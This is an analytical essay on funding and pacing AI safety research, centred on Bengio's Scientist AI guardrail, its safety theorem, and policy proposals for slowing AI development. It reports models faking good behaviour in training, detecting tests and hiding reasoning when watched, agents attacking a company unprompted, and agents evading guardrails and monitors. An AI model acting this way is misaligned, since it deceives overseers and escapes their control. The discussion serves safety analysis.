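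Cotton-Barratt argues that whole fields, like single problems, tend to gain roughly the same benefit from each doubling of resources. This requires that the problems in a field vary widely in difficulty and that their difficulty has little to do with their importance, and it can fail near the beginning or end of a field. Where it holds, the next researcher in a field that has already done 15 times as much work as another adds about a fifteenth as much. This pattern is also a reason to start early. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt supports early work because returns diminish, more people will probably join later, and nobody knows when each risk will arrive.

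### Learning that an approach fails

A failed programme has some value if it shows other people what not to try, but the reason for the failure may be unclear. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality to a problem of unknown difficulty. A lack of progress could mean that the approach is bad, in which case the researchers should switch to another one, or that the problem is hard, in which case every other approach will be slow too.

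Funders can learn more cheaply which programmes work by paying in stages. Suppose they back ten programmes at $30 million each, and one in ten will work. Funding all ten in full costs $300 million per success. Now suppose they first spend $3 million of each programme's budget on a stage that identifies 80% of the bad programmes, and stop funding those. On average 2.8 programmes continue, and the cost per success falls to about $106 million. Even if the first stage also wrongly eliminated half of the good programmes, a success would cost about $184 million.

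Ending projects too readily can discourage the research that funders want. The US National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) cites work suggesting that strict termination rules suit incremental research, whereas research that seeks something new needs a long time horizon and tolerance for early failure. A sensible stopping rule might therefore depend on what the researchers have learned rather than on whether they have already succeeded.

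Cotton-Barratt's update depends on people recognising success, but a safety method can work on today's models and fail on more capable ones. A first stage can reject methods that already fail, but it can't show that the rest will keep working.

### A record of high-risk funding

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which the US government set up in 2009, funds energy research that is too risky for industry. Its programme directors serve three-year terms and have wide discretion to choose and manage projects. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, managers can quickly end a project that fails to progress.

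*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) studies how staff used this power, drawing on the agency's internal data. Staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. The projects they shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term results than others that ended up a similar size. This fits the idea that staff cut the right projects, though the disruption may also have hurt the results.

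Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, found that directors chose about half of their projects despite low scores from outside reviewers. They favoured proposals that divided the reviewers, especially those that at least one reviewer strongly supported. On short-term measures, these projects did as well on average as the rest. A funder can therefore take chances on disputed ideas without an obvious loss of output, which is encouraging for unproven safety research.

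The evidence on final outcomes is weaker. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 startups that received ARPA-E awards in 2010 with similar companies. The 25 later patented at about twice the rate of the others. Promising applicants that ARPA-E turned down patented no more than other companies did, so the difference doesn't simply reflect the kind of company that applies. But ARPA-E may have picked firms that would have patented more anyway.

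The startups had no detectable advantage over similar companies in raising venture capital, surviving, or being sold or listed on a stock market. There were so few firms that the estimate for venture capital is compatible with anything from 30% less than similar companies to five times as much. The startups did better than the rejected applicants. According to Physics Today, the agency objected that the study left out startups that came from university research the agency had sponsored.

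The National Academies reported that ARPA-E had completed more than 200 projects. In 2016, ARPA-E itself counted 45 projects that had attracted over $1.25 billion in private money and 36 that had led to new companies. The reviewers did not expect any of the projects to have transformed the energy sector yet, because that usually takes decades.

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think this way of funding research suits young technologies with a clear mission, in areas where the existing system of innovation works badly. AI safety seems to fit that description, but ARPA-E's patents are evidence only of the second factor in the product, the chance that the research succeeds. Its unclear business results show how a programme can produce inventions without getting people to use them. A safety funder would also get less feedback than ARPA-E, because a bad battery fails in the laboratory or the market,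 while nobody can yet test a safety method on a superintelligence.

### Approaches that fail for different reasons

Bengio's case for variety is strongest when different approaches would fail for different reasons. If ten programmes each have a 10% chance of success and their results are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If they all succeed or fail together, it is still 10%. An intermediate case is a 50% chance that a common obstacle defeats all ten, with each having a 20% chance of success otherwise. The chance of at least one success is then 45%, and the tenth programme adds only 1.3 percentage points.

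The same reasoning applies to safeguards that developers use together. Dung and Mai calculate that if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the probability that all ten fail at once is 1 in 10 billion when failures are independent and 10% when they always coincide.

One study compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. It found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shares almost all its weaknesses with a version in which an AI gives the feedback, and with "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer were not much easier than producing one. Bengio's Scientist AI had fewer weaknesses but a high "safety tax", the extra expense or lost performance that comes with making a system safe.

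Dung and Mai also see promise in combining AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. Debate may expose deception that representation engineering would miss, and representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses. But in their analysis, both could fail if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. They describe the comparison as highly exploratory. It rests on theory and existing studies, not on tests of the techniques together.

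A funder may do better with a programme that is less likely to succeed if it could work where existing methods fail. Suppose existing methods have a 50% chance of being enough. A new method with a 30% chance of working adds nothing if it works only where the existing ones do. A method with a 10% chance of working, independent of whether the existing ones are enough, raises the overall chance of success from 50% to 55%.

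### Research that raises the risk

None of the five factors can be negative, so their product leaves out research that makes a catastrophe more likely. Research could do this by speeding up AI development. RLHF, for example, made models more useful, and more useful models bring in money to build stronger ones.

A safety programme could do more harm than good if it brought advanced AI forward even slightly. Suppose that each extra year before advanced AI arrives would let researchers lower the risk by a tenth. Losing one day then costs about 0.03% of the $34 trillion expected loss, or $9 billion. A $30 million programme that sped up AI by a day would have to remove about 300 times as much risk to break even as one that didn't. A funder who can't rule out a one-day speed-up therefore can't be sure that a programme does more good than harm, even though almost any programme passes a break-even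 calculation that ignores this effect.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) reports that foundations, governments and companies fund alignment research without a common way to screen for this effect. It also reports that there is no standard test for whether interpretability, the study of how models work internally, does more for safety than for capability. Research on detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, may also help people write them.

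Gan's model suggests that screening safety projects for effects on capability could be valuable. In it, a regulator must set a rule for dividing computing power before knowing how safety research works. In one version, the rule can leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. That gap closes if the regulator knows whether safety work also advances capability, but knowing whether safety research is weak doesn't narrow it. Gan assumes that the regulator can find out for free and with certainty, which no funder can. Advancing capability also has benefits in this model, because customers get better services sooner and the regulator can then put more into safety. The result supports checking for such effects, but not rejecting every project that has them.

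Research can also give false assurance. Dung and Mai warn that representation engineering, especially when developers combine it with further training, might teach a model to deceive people more effectively instead of making it honest. Developers would then see fewer signs of danger even though the system was just as dangerous.

Even accurate results can raise the total risk if they encourage a launch. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of killing everyone if its developer launches it, and there is a 50% chance of a launch. The total risk is 0.5%. If research lowers the risk from a launch to 0.8%, but reassures the developer so much that a launch becomes certain, the total risk rises to 0.8%. In this example, the research lowers the total risk only if the chance of a launch stays below 62.5%.

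## Scientist AI as a worked case

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI, the agenda he had in mind when he said it would be irrational not to try. LawZero wants to train an AI that explains what it observes and estimates how likely statements are to be true, but has no goals of its own. People would first use it to judge whether another AI's proposed action is likely to cause harm.

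### How Scientist AI would work

Companies first train a language model to continue text that people have written, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results that score well. Bengio thinks a model can pick up human drives such as self-preservation in the first stage, and other unintended goals in the second. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that would understand the world without trying to change it. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares this to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. One part of the system, a world model, would generate theories to explain the data, and another part would use those theories to answer questions.

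LawZero has since explained that the model would train on much the same text that companies use now, but software would label each statement first. Most statements would become "communication acts". For example, the model would read that a flat-earth society's website made a certain claim in 2025. That record would be true even if the claim were false. Only direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs would appear as facts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would choose the labels source by source, so nobody would have to check every statement.

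The model, which LawZero calls the Predictor, would then learn to explain these records. To explain why someone said the Earth is flat, it would have to assign a probability to the Earth being flat. Its explanation could also include other hypotheses, such as that the speaker belongs to a group with mistaken beliefs. These hypotheses would take the same form as the proven facts, so a user could use that form to ask whether something is true, instead of asking what a person would say about it. The answer should approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad set of starting assumptions after accounting for all the data.

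The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. This rules out even a reward for future accuracy. An AI pursuing future accuracy might lie to get more computing power, or try to make the world easier to predict. Bengio's extreme example is that it might kill everyone. The Predictor would instead learn only from a fixed set of past data.

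To act as a guardrail, the Predictor would estimate the probability of a particular harm with and without another system's proposed action. Software would block the action if the difference exceeded a threshold. LawZero's mathematical version measures the difference in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. An action that raised the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would score about 2.3. Bengio says society should choose the threshold, depending on the kind of harm.

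He also plans a more ambitious version that can act. Software could query the Predictor for actions that would achieve a user's goal without causing harm, and then carry them out. He expects this to take years, so LawZero is working on the guardrail first in case there is little time.

### What the theorem proves

The 2025 paper used no equations and offered hard guarantees only in the limit as computing power increases. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues try to show that the Predictor is unlikely to be dangerous at any point in its training. They argue that the most harmful plans need many coordinated steps, and that a system not aiming at the harm is very unlikely to take them all by chance.

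*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with the game of Go. If 1 in 100 possible moves is good enough, and a player needs about 100 such moves to win, a random player wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. If all possible Predictors are sorted into bands by how far they are from the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training has favoured some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one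 in a million. If C is a billion, the limit is 1, which rules out nothing.

The safety claim therefore depends on C and R being small, and Bengio and colleagues argue for this without measuring either. They think C is small because training never rewards harmful consequences, so it does not directly favor the dangerous Predictors. The argument also requires the starting assumptions and the data to be neutral. It would fail if someone chose the data to steer the Predictor's users towards a harmful result.

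The Go example doesn't show how small R is. A random player almost never wins, but the theorem needs dangerous Predictors to be rare even among those that already predict well. Among Go programs that closely predict professionals' moves, many would beat an amateur. Bengio and colleagues recognise that they need this stronger claim, and argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to understate harm in many answers, in a coordinated way, with each false answer taking it further from the training target. That is plausible for a plan that needs thousands of false answers, but less so for one that needs a handful.

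Even if its conditions hold, the theorem covers only harm from goals hidden in the Predictor. It doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, misuse of an honest system, agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. It also measures danger by the evidence in the data, which can differ from the actual danger. If a new chemical were lethal but nothing in the data indicated this, a Predictor that called it harmless could still count as safe.

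### What LawZero has tested, and how confident Bengio is

LawZero began with about $30 million. In April 2026 Bengio said it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with several governments. He expected those negotiations to bring the total into the hundreds of millions "pretty soon", which he thought would pay for a proof of concept. According to Wiblin, a model as large as the leading companies' would cost billions. Bengio hopes a successful proof of concept would persuade companies, governments or donors to pay for a model of that size.

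He described two kinds of experiment that LawZero was planning. In one, it would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would give a larger existing model increasing amounts of Scientist AI training to see whether deception falls without a loss of ability. The second kind is cheaper and closer to something companies could use, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to models trained from scratch.

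LawZero had already found ability hard to measure. Most of the open-weight models it tried (models anyone can download and modify) scored lower on benchmarks after even a little extra training of any kind. Bengio suspects that their developers had tuned them to the benchmarks, so a lower score after Scientist AI training might not mean that the model had become less able.

The July 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no test results. It specifies what the labelling software must do but provides no finished algorithm, and it presents experiments on existing models as a possible source of later evidence.

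Bengio's confidence has grown much faster than the experimental evidence. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to solve the problem. In April 2025 he said "it's not obvious we can do that" about building a capable AI without goals (Bengio, in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*). By November he was "more than ever convinced" that people could build completely trustworthy machines. In January 2026 he said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year and he was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals was possible. He acknowledged that few people working on catastrophic AI risk agreed.

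In April 2026 he attributed the change mostly to about eight months of mathematical work, in which he turned his early intuitions into precise conditions for safety. Because he is an expert, his confidence is some evidence that the mathematics is promising, but it is much weaker evidence that a trained system will meet the theorem's conditions. He also warns that wanting to feel good about their work biases people, himself included.

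### Whether a strong predictor can stay free of goals

Critics have long worried that any sufficiently capable system with a lasting aim, even predicting well, will seek power and try to preserve itself. Bengio replies that earlier designs for question-answering AI had this problem because their designers assumed they would have to reward good predictions in the real world. Consequence-invariant training removes that reward. It also rules out picking the version of the Predictor that does best after release, because that would favour versions whose answers changed the world in helpful ways.

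Training could still happen to produce a system that internally pursues a goal it was never rewarded for. Against this, Bengio relies on the theorem, and therefore on C and R being small. He also expects the Predictor's written hypotheses to expose some hidden aims, because each hypothesis has to contribute to an accurate prediction. But Bengio and colleagues concede that the Predictor might hold beliefs it can't put into words, which would not appear in its explanations.

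When asked after his November 2025 talk which part would be hardest, Bengio said the Predictor's statements might gradually stop meaning what people take them to mean. He said he had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, and he proposed tests that compare the Predictor's use of language with an ordinary model's. The danger is serious for a guardrail because the Predictor's answer of "no harm" could be honest but rely on a different meaning of "harm".

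An AI's predictions can also influence events even if the AI has no hidden goal. If people trust its election forecast enough, the forecast may decide the result, and two different forecasts could each come true. In LawZero's design, the Predictor estimates what would happen if it released a particular answer, and separate software chooses between self-fulfilling answers using rules that people can inspect.

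*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on an online forum, argues that a system without goals could still be dangerous. Asked how to cure cancer, it might give a series of steps that includes building an AI agent. The guardrail is supposed to catch such answers, because the Predictor would also estimate the harm from releasing them, but this works only if the Predictor classifies the plan as dangerous.

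Bengio and colleagues also acknowledged in 2025 that someone could turn Scientist AI into an unguarded agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and telling it what happened next. Bengio answers that the real problem is unintended agency, and that people who don't want an agent can avoid asking such questions. This addresses accidents, but many companies and governments want agents. The programme would protect them only if his later, agentic version also worked, or if they kept the guardrail in place.

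### Whether it can keep up with systems that act

The forum critique also argues that a passive system will fall behind AI that can explore. Observation alone often can't show which of two things causes the other, whereas an agent can change one and see what happens. But the Predictor's data would include records of experiments and of other agents' actions and their results, so it could learn from interventions it did not make. Bengio adds that a good predictor can estimate which experiment would teach scientists the most. Someone else would still have to act to produce new results, and for now LawZero would have to retrain the system to make full use of them.

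Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models because it would have to reason in steps that support one another. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, companies would have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that companies don't really understand his work yet, and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their existing models. His claim about capability remains a prediction until LawZero compares models of equal size.

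The system might also be too cautious to be useful. If what it learns from mathematics and science doesn't carry over to subjects such as psychology or politics, it will often give probabilities far from both 0 and 1. Bengio sees this as a safe way to fail. But a guardrail that blocked every action it was unsure about could stop so much ordinary work that companies would turn it off.

The guardrail most needs to keep up with the system it checks when that system is trying to get past it. Bengio says the task is "hopeless" if an adversary can search freely for weaknesses, because no neural network is perfect. He proposes that the guardrail reject questions when it has low confidence in its estimate, and that developers train the agent and the guardrail together so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's errors. But LawZero's first product would check agents that other companies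 had trained, so it couldn't rely on joint training.

Bengio says a guardrail needs less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. Yet he also criticises companies' smaller monitors because a smarter agent could find loopholes in them. Honesty would stop Scientist AI from helping an agent deceive people, but the agent could still fool Scientist AI itself. LawZero could test for this weakness by training agents to get harmful actions past the guardrail.

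### Whether companies would use it

A guardrail as capable as the system it checks would roughly double the computing cost, since a company would have to train two models. Bengio accepted that estimate but noted that using a second full-scale language model as a monitor also doubles the cost. Compared with that alternative, the guardrail's main extra expense is developing and testing a new method.

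Bengio thinks attention is scarcer than money. Wiblin worried that companies were moving so fast that they might be unable to act even on good results, and his summary cites critics who expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might gamble on a different approach. Bengio preferred a coalition of governments that would pay for advanced AI and share control of it. He also expects early demand from industries where an unreliable agent could do great damage, and thinks public pressure or stronger legal liability could persuade other companies.

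None of this shows that anyone has agreed to use Scientist AI. A safety tool that works and adds little cost is easier to adopt than a pause in development, but companies still need time to test it. If loss of control becomes possible within a few years, the agentic version could easily come too late.

### The programme in the product of probabilities

Multiplying the five factors from the previous section gives the programme's chance of preventing a catastrophe. None of them has been measured for Scientist AI, but some have more evidence behind them than others.

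| Factor | Basis for an estimate now | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | Judgement, informed by tests in which models deceived people or resisted replacement | More capable models still deceive people after companies try to fix them | The companies' fixes keep working as models improve |
| Chance of success | A theorem whose main conditions nobody has measured | Deception falls steadily with Scientist AI training, and ability does not | Statements change their meaning, or the system is unsure about almost everything |
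| Share of the risk removed | Judgement, with limits set by what the theorem leaves out | The guardrail stops agents trained to defeat it | Agents get past it, or most of the danger comes from misuse |
| Adoption in time | Rough cost estimates, and little sign of interest from companies | A leading company tests it, or governments fund a full-scale model | Development stays too fast for companies to change methods |
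| Nobody else finds a solution | Judgement about how rival methods will fare | Rival methods fail in cases that Scientist AI handles | Companies make ordinary models reliably honest |

A sceptic who accepts the 1% risk might give the programme a 2% chance of success and think that success would remove a fifth of the risk. If the sceptic also puts the chance of adoption in time at 10% and the chance that nobody else finds a solution at 50%, the programme has a 1 in 500,000 chance of preventing extinction. An enthusiast who puts the same four factors at 50%, 50%, 40% and 80% gets 1 in 1,250. These figures are illustrative, but the two estimates differ by a factor of 400 even though both assume a 1% risk.

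At $10 million for each American life, even the sceptic's figure is worth $6.8 billion, nearly 200 times what LawZero had raised by April 2026. But if a full-scale model cost $5 billion, that sum would barely cover it. A sceptic could therefore support LawZero's small experiments and still refuse to pay for the large model until the experiments produced results. This fits Bengio's plan to use small demonstrations to attract larger funders.

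The estimates also depend on one another. Bengio agrees with Wiblin that current models probably represent the truth internally, because doing so helps them predict. If so, both Scientist AI and researchers trying to read those representations directly could make use of them. Scientist AI may then succeed mostly when those researchers do too, which would make it worth less than these figures suggest.

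Scientist AI could also add to the danger if it succeeds. Bengio and colleagues list helping people build smarter AI as one of its main uses. If it reasoned better than current models, companies could use it to speed up their work or remove the guardrail.

The 1% premise affects only the first factor, which is the same for every programme that addresses this risk. If the risk were 2%, Scientist AI would be worth twice as much, but so would AI debate, interpretability research and better versions of the companies' existing safeguards, and their ranking wouldn't change. Bengio doesn't claim otherwise, since he told Wiblin that people should try all of these methods.

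The case for Scientist AI over its rivals has to come from the other four factors, and the strongest argument is that it may fail for different reasons than they do. Wiblin noted that Anthropic used its Mythos model to monitor Mythos itself. He thought that even a less intelligent Scientist AI could be useful as an independent judge because its developers would have built it differently. *AI Safety (2026)* similarly treats it as one layer of protection, to be combined with independent checks and controls on the whole system. How much that layer adds depends on whether it catches dangerous actions that the others miss. Researchers could measure this by giving each layer the same set of actions.

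If the 1% includes the loss of democracy, as in Bengio's broader reading, the premise also supports work unrelated to making AI honest. For example, he says too few researchers are working on ways for countries that distrust each other to verify an AI treaty, and a 1% risk is as good a reason to fund that work as to fund LawZero.

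## Whether promising research justifies continuing to build

Research can remove enough risk to be well worth funding and still leave an AI system too dangerous to build, as Russell's limit illustrates. A developer deciding whether to continue therefore needs to know how much risk is left.

The case for continuing to build also depends on whether the developer waits for the result. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and research has a 30% chance of lowering that to 0.1%. A developer who launches regardless of the result runs a risk of 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 7%. One who launches only if the research succeeds runs a risk of 0.03%. The research is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from being willing to stop. The developer must also recognise failure. If one failure in five is mistaken for a success, the risk rises from 0.03% to 1.4%.

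Bengio claims that it would be irrational not to try a research agenda just because it comes without a guarantee. That doesn't justify launching a system without one, because a failed launch could kill everyone, while a failed research programme usually wastes money and time.

### Continue, slow down or stop

Anthropic's chief executive makes the developers' case for continuing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison between building AI and rolling dice with fixed odds. Anthropic builds advanced AI while investing in safety and hopes that rivals will copy its practices, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell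 the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

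The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this strategy could be justified only by the belief that careful operation and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That seems right. If the best available practice still left a 5% chance of extinction, that chance would remain even if every company adopted it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's own standard is "woefully inadequate".

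Amodei does want development to slow down, and he gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability and more testing among his other proposed uses for that time.

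Dario Amodei thought a pause made little sense when others called for one in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria, but calls current models a "gold mine". He proposes that outside evaluators first work inside each company, that companies in democracies then agree on limits to their speed, and that global coordination be attempted after that. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both supported the essay, according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

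Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody knows how to choose a superintelligence's goals. A method that works on weak systems may fail on the first one strong enough to take over, and people would not get a second attempt. They think no existing research agenda is close to adequate. In the earlier example, they would put the 30% chance of success near zero, so launching anyway would carry almost the full risk.

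It is hard to be confident that every agenda will fail, including some that nobody has tested. But the case for a ban doesn't require that confidence, because a developer can't rely on an agenda that might work if nobody can tell beforehand whether it has. The case also assumes that a ban would hold, or at least that trying to impose one would be less dangerous than the alternatives.

### A cap of 1% a month

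The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from a group that forecasts AI development, describes four ways the US government could slow its companies down:

1. A temporary pause. Companies would stop improving their best models, for instance by using all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Capability research would get what was left.
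3. A lag. Companies could use AI to develop new AI only if the model they used had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. A cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the danger each company was creating, and the government would limit it, for example to a 1% existential risk per month.

Under the second option, companies would have to publish nearly all their safety code and results. Auditors then wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this computing power to make its AI more capable would be giving the results to its rivals.

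The group thought the fourth option was best if the government could run it well. Companies could meet the cap by choosing safer but less efficient methods, while the other options would reward them only for going slowly. But the assessors would have to make subjective judgements under pressure from the companies.

A cap of 1% a month on the risk of catastrophe permits a large total risk. A company that ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would run a total risk of about 17% (1 − 0.99¹⁸), and three such companies would together run a risk of 42%. This is close to the group's own example, in which the cap lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. The 18 months is the group's illustrative figure for how long it would take, at full speed, to get from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

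Slowing down would make that period longer, and the total risk rises with every month. Over 30 months, three companies at the cap would reach a total risk of 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each company would have to average less than 0.6% a month. A limit on the total risk would avoid this problem.

The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold "enormously high", and it would allow one company to take in a single month the 1% risk that Bengio rejects altogether. The cap makes sense only if the risk without it would be much higher. If the total risk from all companies were 1%, the cap would do nothing, because no company could exceed 1% in any month.

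By November 2026, writers on the group's own blog were arguing against a closely related scheme, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects auditors to rely on contestable judgements, and companies to carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval". He also compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

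In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) prefer to limit capability research directly. They estimate that capping it at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI development by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

The steps Anthropic has taken so far, and the longer wait Amodei proposes, would provide much less time than the year or two he says he wants. He proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the longer wait would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, and that the 14-day wait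 would delay it by about four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Delaying a single training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These estimates are uncertain medians from the AI Futures Project's own model.

Lifland thinks a year or two would not be enough either. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. If the negotiations failed and China kept racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

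### Gan's model of a ceiling and a deadline

Proposals to slow AI down usually promise to limit both the danger and the delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines when a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how well safety research works. As in Gan's other model, customers, capability research and safety research compete for the developer's computing power. The chance of losing control in a given month, if it has not happened already, is roughly

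[h + k × speed] × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of operating the current model, and k × speed is the danger of moving to a stronger one. S is accumulated safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger. Both h and k rise as AI becomes more capable.

Gan sets the ceiling at a total hazard of 4.9% a month for three companies, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the danger of just operating the final model would be 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that danger about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

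At what Gan calls the fitted productivity, a month of safety research using 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later danger. Under the model's assumptions, using all the computing power, 20 times as much, makes the research only 2.7 times as fast, because half of the original learning needs no dedicated computing power and the rest grows with the square root of the computing power used. At this maximum speed, halving the danger takes 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months, allowing for rounding.

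The regulator has 30 months. Full-speed development takes 18, and the deadline allows another 12, which is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American development stopped. If safety research were half as productive, the minimum of 17.2 months would double to more than 34, which is past the deadline. For the regulator to keep both promises, productivity must be more than 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value, because at 0.57 safety research would leave no computing power for building anything.

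Gan's main policy gives a full year to safety research and then repeats the original course of development. Because computing power doubles every six months, the developer can retrace that course with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%. In the strictest version, safety research gets all the rest and customers get nothing for the whole 30 months. Cheaper versions leave customers with more:

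| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Risk of catastrophe at fitted productivity | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of computing power to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |
| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9%, and it breaks the ceiling | 4.7% |

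If productivity is only 0.69, the strictest policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Full-speed development has a 75% risk at the fitted productivity. Gan does not know whether any policy can keep both promises if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

The ceiling alone guarantees very little safety. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's policies are much safer because they keep the hazard well below the ceiling until near the end.

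These results all depend on judgements rather than measurements. Gan takes the 75% figure from the AI Futures Project, along with its guess that regulation could reduce the risk to 40%. Gan then treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be to achieve it. The fitted productivity therefore reflects the forecasters' optimism and adds no evidence for it. Someone who doubts that a year of research would lower the risk that much has no reason to accept the 8% figure.

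If safety research does nothing, slowing down can increase the risk. Minimum shares of computing power then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer operating dangerous models without learning anything that protects them. A lag on the models used for research, set at 21 months in Gan's example, raises it by 16.8 points. These results depend on Gan's assumption that the danger ends once development is complete. They aren't evidence against a ban, because nobody would build the most dangerous models under a ban that held.

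Gan's model gives limited support to Amodei's idea that safety research is worth more once there are better AI models to study. If safety research stays equally productive, a 12-month pause is best at the beginning, where it lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research becomes more productive as AI models improve and much of the earlier knowledge no longer applies. When Gan assumes that productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts in the tenth month and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. A developer who waits too long faces most of the danger unprotected.

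### Evidence on how productive safety research is

Researchers can't yet measure how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. They can measure whether a method makes a model behave better in tests, but that is evidence about extinction risk only if behavior in those tests predicts what the model would do when it had the opportunity to cause serious harm.

Recent experience gives reason to doubt this. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that, according to testers, OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If a new training method reduced bad behaviour in such tests, it might have made the model safer, or only better at detecting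 tests. In the example at the start of this section, confusing the two raised the risk from 0.03% to 1.4%.

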